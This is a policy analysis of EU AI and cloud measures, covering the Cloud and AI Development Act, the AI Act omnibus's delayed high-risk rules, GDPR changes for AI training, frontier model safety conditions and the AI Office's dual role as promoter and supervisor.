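In April 2025 the Commission promised to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, which requires growth of about 17% a year over seven years or 25% over five. Permits are a major obstacle because they often take more than 48 months. A company that applied in December 2026 and waited 48 months would get its permit in December 2030, eight months after the five-year mark, and would have 16 months to build before the seven-year mark. The faster target therefore depends on projects that are already well advanced or on much quicker permits.

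The Cloud and AI Development Act is the Commission's main legal measure in this area. The Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026, about two months late. Unlike the two plans, the act will be binding if Parliament and the Council adopt it, because it is a regulation.

According to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the proposal addresses two problems: the EU has too little computing capacity, and it depends on foreign companies for the cloud and AI services that run on this capacity. Adding capacity could increase this dependence. American cloud companies have the money and experience to build data centres quickly, but if they build most of the new ones, the EU will be at least as dependent as before.

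The proposal contains a four-level system of cloud sovereignty for sensitive government work. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that no American provider could legally meet the system's standards because of the CLOUD Act, the American law on access to data stored abroad. This is plausible for the strictest level but seems too sweeping for all four, since the lower levels presumably demand less.

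The act was still at an early stage in late 2026. Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and Parliament's researchers still listed it as legislation in progress a week later. The act can't shorten the wait for permits until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

### Should Europe prefer its own suppliers?

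The Apply AI Strategy encourages a European preference, especially in the public sector and for open-source software. IO+'s *EU rolls out two strategies to accelerate AI adoption* calls this a "buy European" preference. It is voluntary under the strategy, but the cloud act could turn part of it into law.

One argument for it is Europe's dependence on American technology, which extends beyond the cloud market that Draghi described. American firms dominate almost every major layer of software, according to a study for Parliament's industry committee cited by European Parliament Research. This exposes European governments to American law and to political pressure, at a time when Washington is pushing the EU to weaken its digital rules. Another argument is that a public contract gives a young company income and a customer it can show to others, both of which European AI companies have found hard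 to get.

The most direct opposition comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies. Its statement, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), calls the proposal discriminatory and warns that it could fragment the market. The association is defending its members' sales, but its warning about fragmentation deserves attention. If each government decided for itself which work was sensitive, a cloud provider could face different demands in every country. That would hurt European providers too, and Draghi had blamed this kind of split market for holding back start-ups.

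Excluding the largest suppliers also leaves fewer bidders, which tends to raise prices, and smaller European companies may not offer the same range of services. The United States could retaliate on trade while the EU still needs American chips for its gigafactories.

The preference for European products is easiest to defend for sensitive public data, such as police or defence records, because a lower price would hardly make up for access by a foreign government. It is much harder to defend for a small manufacturer choosing software to inspect its products. Such a firm already struggles with the cost of AI. It has little need of the preference if European products are as good and as cheap, and steering it towards a weaker or more expensive one would work against the strategy's main purpose.

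## What the plans meant for the AI Act

In the action plan, the European Commission presented the AI Act as an advantage for European companies. One set of rules would apply across the single market, and the quality that the act requires would be "a selling point for European providers". The Commission thought the act's success would depend mainly on how workable its rules were, so it offered to help companies follow them.

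Part of this help now exists, including the AI Act Service Desk, which was working by October 2025 and has an online checker that tells companies whether the act applies to them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists guidelines on the act's bans and on what counts as an AI system, as well as the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies that want to prepare early. COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* mentions further guidelines on transparency and a voluntary code for marking AI-generated content.

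The help for high-risk systems is less advanced. The act required the Commission to explain by February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, but in July the explanation was still a draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Regulatory sandboxes are also delayed. These let a company develop and test an AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the regulator, before selling it. Every member state was supposed to have access to one by August 2026, but the deadline is now August 2027.

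### From helping companies to changing the law

Many companies wanted a delay. In July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, the group behind most of the money pledged to InvestAI, published an open letter in which more than 40 company leaders, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission ruled this out within days. In September Draghi made a narrower request. He said the first rules had caused few problems, but asked the EU to pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks.

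In October the European Commission still relied on guidance. It wrote in the Apply AI Strategy that uncertainty and a lack of guidance were the biggest obstacles to implementing the act, and that a significant number of member states had not yet set up the responsible authorities. Six weeks later, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), part of the digital omnibus package, proposed amending the act itself.

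This is in some tension with the action plan, where the Commission had written that the EU should "first gain experience in applying these new horizontal rules" before it considered new AI legislation. The high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply. However, the Commission probably meant legislation that added duties, and the action plan had already raised the possibility of simplification.

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would start once standards and guidance were ready. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives the latest possible start dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in the act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that in March 2026 Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, to fix these dates so that companies would know them in advance.

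The fixed dates remained in the final text after negotiations with the Council. Support for that text was weaker, at 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council agreed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

### What changed and what did not

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is the final version of the AI omnibus. Its main changes are these:

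| | Original AI Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under existing safety laws | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI models | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Same dates |
| Marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date, but older systems had until 2 December 2026 |
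| AI that creates intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Simplified quality management | Only for the smallest firms | For all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies |
| Firms just above the size limit for small and medium-sized ones | Same treatment as large firms | Simplified documentation and lower maximum fines |
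| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Firms must support it, with no guaranteed level |

Most duties for high-risk systems stay the same. The largest exception is machinery, which moves from the AI Act's direct rules to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people.

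The omnibus loosened parts of the act but also added the new ban. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes of the University of Brighton attributes this mix of changes to the debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

### Example: a company that sells recruitment software

The Commission lists software for sorting CVs, for example, as high-risk because an unfair system can deny people jobs. Under the old timetable, a company with 40 employees that sells such software would have had to comply by August 2026, but it now has 16 more months.

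By December 2027 the firm must manage the software's risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. It must also monitor the software after selling it. As a small firm, it may use a simplified form for the documentation and simplify some parts of the quality system. It can assess its own compliance, since biometric systems are the only listed use for which the act involves outside assessors.

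Some rules already apply. The company has had to promote AI knowledge among its staff since February 2025. If the software is meant to read candidates' emotions in video interviews, it probably falls under a ban that took effect the same month. If it includes a chatbot for candidates, the transparency rules have covered it since August 2026. The company may also use sensitive data, such as candidates' ethnic origin, to test for bias, but only where other data would not be enough and under strict safeguards.

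An AI system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The company could keep selling the same version to new customers after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then put off major improvements. It may not last long for software that changes every few months, but that depends heavily on which changes regulators treat as significant.

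### Personal data for AI training

The Commission proposed a second omnibus on the same day, covering data protection, cookies, data sharing and the reporting of cyber incidents. This one is not yet law. Its most important change for AI would be a new article in the GDPR that lets companies rely on a "legitimate interest" when they process personal data to develop and run AI. A company that does so doesn't need people's consent, but it has to weigh its own interest against their rights. Many AI developers already rely on legitimate interest, although this is legally disputed, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. The new article would settle much of the dispute in the developers' favour.

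The Council of the European Union agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council accepted the rule on AI training but kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted a narrower definition, which would have taken some data outside the GDPR for companies that cannot identify the people behind it.

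The Council's version drew criticism from both sides. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which often takes technology companies to court, calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI* and says it creates massive loopholes for AI. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, instead accuses the Council of retreating from simplification in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. Both have a point, because the Council loosened the rules for AI training but left the broader definition unchanged.

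Parliament is further behind than the Council. Its political groups still disagreed widely in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) reported on the Council's deal and expected Parliament's position in February 2027. The two can start negotiating only after that.

### Was the delay justified?

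Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were late, that complying with the act is expensive, that this expense holds European firms back, and that more time would help. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

The standards were late. They turn the act's general duties into technical instructions, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the act. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second in August. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Companies can comply without standards, but they have to work out for themselves what is good enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

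The cost of complying with the high-risk rules is uncertain. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives about €29,300 per system a year. If the first estimate is a one-off cost, the second is roughly four to six times as high over five years, at €146,500. Both are forecasts, since no company has yet had to comply with the rules. Either amount could hurt a start-up with one product but would hardly matter to a company as large as Airbus.

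*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates the whole package will save €5 billion by 2029. This figure is also of little help in judging the changes to the AI Act, because it includes the cookie and data rules that Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on.

The weakest claim is that these costs hold Europe back. Europe trailed the United States in AI long before the act existed, and AI use among EU firms grew quickly in 2025, when the first rules began to apply. The act imposes hardly any duties on the ways most firms use AI. American companies must also follow it when they sell in the EU, although a large company can spread the cost over more customers. The act may still discourage some firms, particularly if they can't tell whether it covers them, but this is an argument for clearer guidance at least as much as for a delay.

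Whether the extra time helps depends on what the EU does with it. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the act too demanding, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" (Raposo 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). She is right that most of the burden remains. Parliament's fixed dates give companies certainty, but they also mean that the high-risk rules will start in December 2027 even if most of the standards are still missing. The EU could then face the same argument again.

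In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions warned that the digital omnibus would become the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. That seems too strong for the AI Act part as adopted, which keeps the main protections and adds a ban, but it fits the proposed changes to the GDPR better. Still, the delay has a downside that the estimates above leave out. A job applicant rejected by a biased system in early 2027 will lack the act's high-risk protections, although existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

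The missing standards were a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules. Much less evidence supported the broader claim that the act was holding back European AI.

### Do the plans add safety conditions for the most powerful models?

Both plans treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal for Europe. The European Commission defines AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can. The action plan links the gigafactories and new investment to this goal, and the Apply AI Strategy also links the competitions for open frontier models to it.

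The strategy calls for safety and security to be "integral features" of European frontier models, and RAISE is to support research on safe and secure frontier AI. But in its plans for frontier models, the Commission sets no test that a model must pass before it receives computing time or before its developers release it, and does not say what level of risk would be too high. It relies on the AI Act for binding safety rules.

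The act does cover these models. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. JUPITER, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents, could reach that threshold in around 12 days if the whole machine trained one model at 40% of its theoretical speed. So the winner of a competition could well fall under these rules, even if it used only a fraction of the machine.

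Two gaps remain. The winning models will be open, and nobody can reliably recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a required safety test before release would be especially useful. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, while the Commission wants secure computing capacity to train models for defence. The strategy promises "safety by design" in its passage on space, but this is a statement of intent that no regulator can enforce.

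Even the existing duties are fairly loose in practice. Developers mostly rely on a voluntary code of practice to show they comply. According to the European Parliament timeline, the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

### Can one AI Office promote and supervise AI?

The AI Office helps companies through the Service Desk. Under the Apply AI Strategy, it also hosts yearly meetings on innovation policy and sets up boards to discuss the strategy's progress. At the same time, it supervises general-purpose models.

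The omnibus made the AI Office a much more powerful regulator. It now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for supervising AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold recruitment software based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. A national authority would normally supervise the 40-person company in the example if it used someone else's model. The AI Office can inspect business premises, demand access to systems and impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

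There are good reasons to combine the two roles. Few public bodies have staff who understand advanced models, and regulators who talk to developers regularly are likely to write more practical guidance. But the Commission wants European models to succeed and may pay for part of their development. If a competition winner's model turned out to be dangerous, the AI Office would have to act against a project that the Commission had chosen and supported. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, but the AI Office is a department of the Commission.

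The omnibus contains some safeguards. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations, and companies can challenge its fines at the EU's Court of Justice. When a national authority suspects a violation and asks the AI Office to look into it, the office has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't. These rules make it harder for the office to ignore a problem that someone else has found, but they do less about problems that only the office can notice.

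The AI Office's funding is another weak point. The EU regulation says the Office must have "adequate resources", but it sets no amount and leaves the decision to the annual budget. A supervisor with too few experts may be unintentionally lenient. There is little evidence so far of how strict the Office is, because its power to fine model developers began only in August 2026. Separate managers and budgets for promotion and enforcement would reduce the conflict between the two roles while keeping the staff's expertise together, and the Commission could arrange much of this without a new law.
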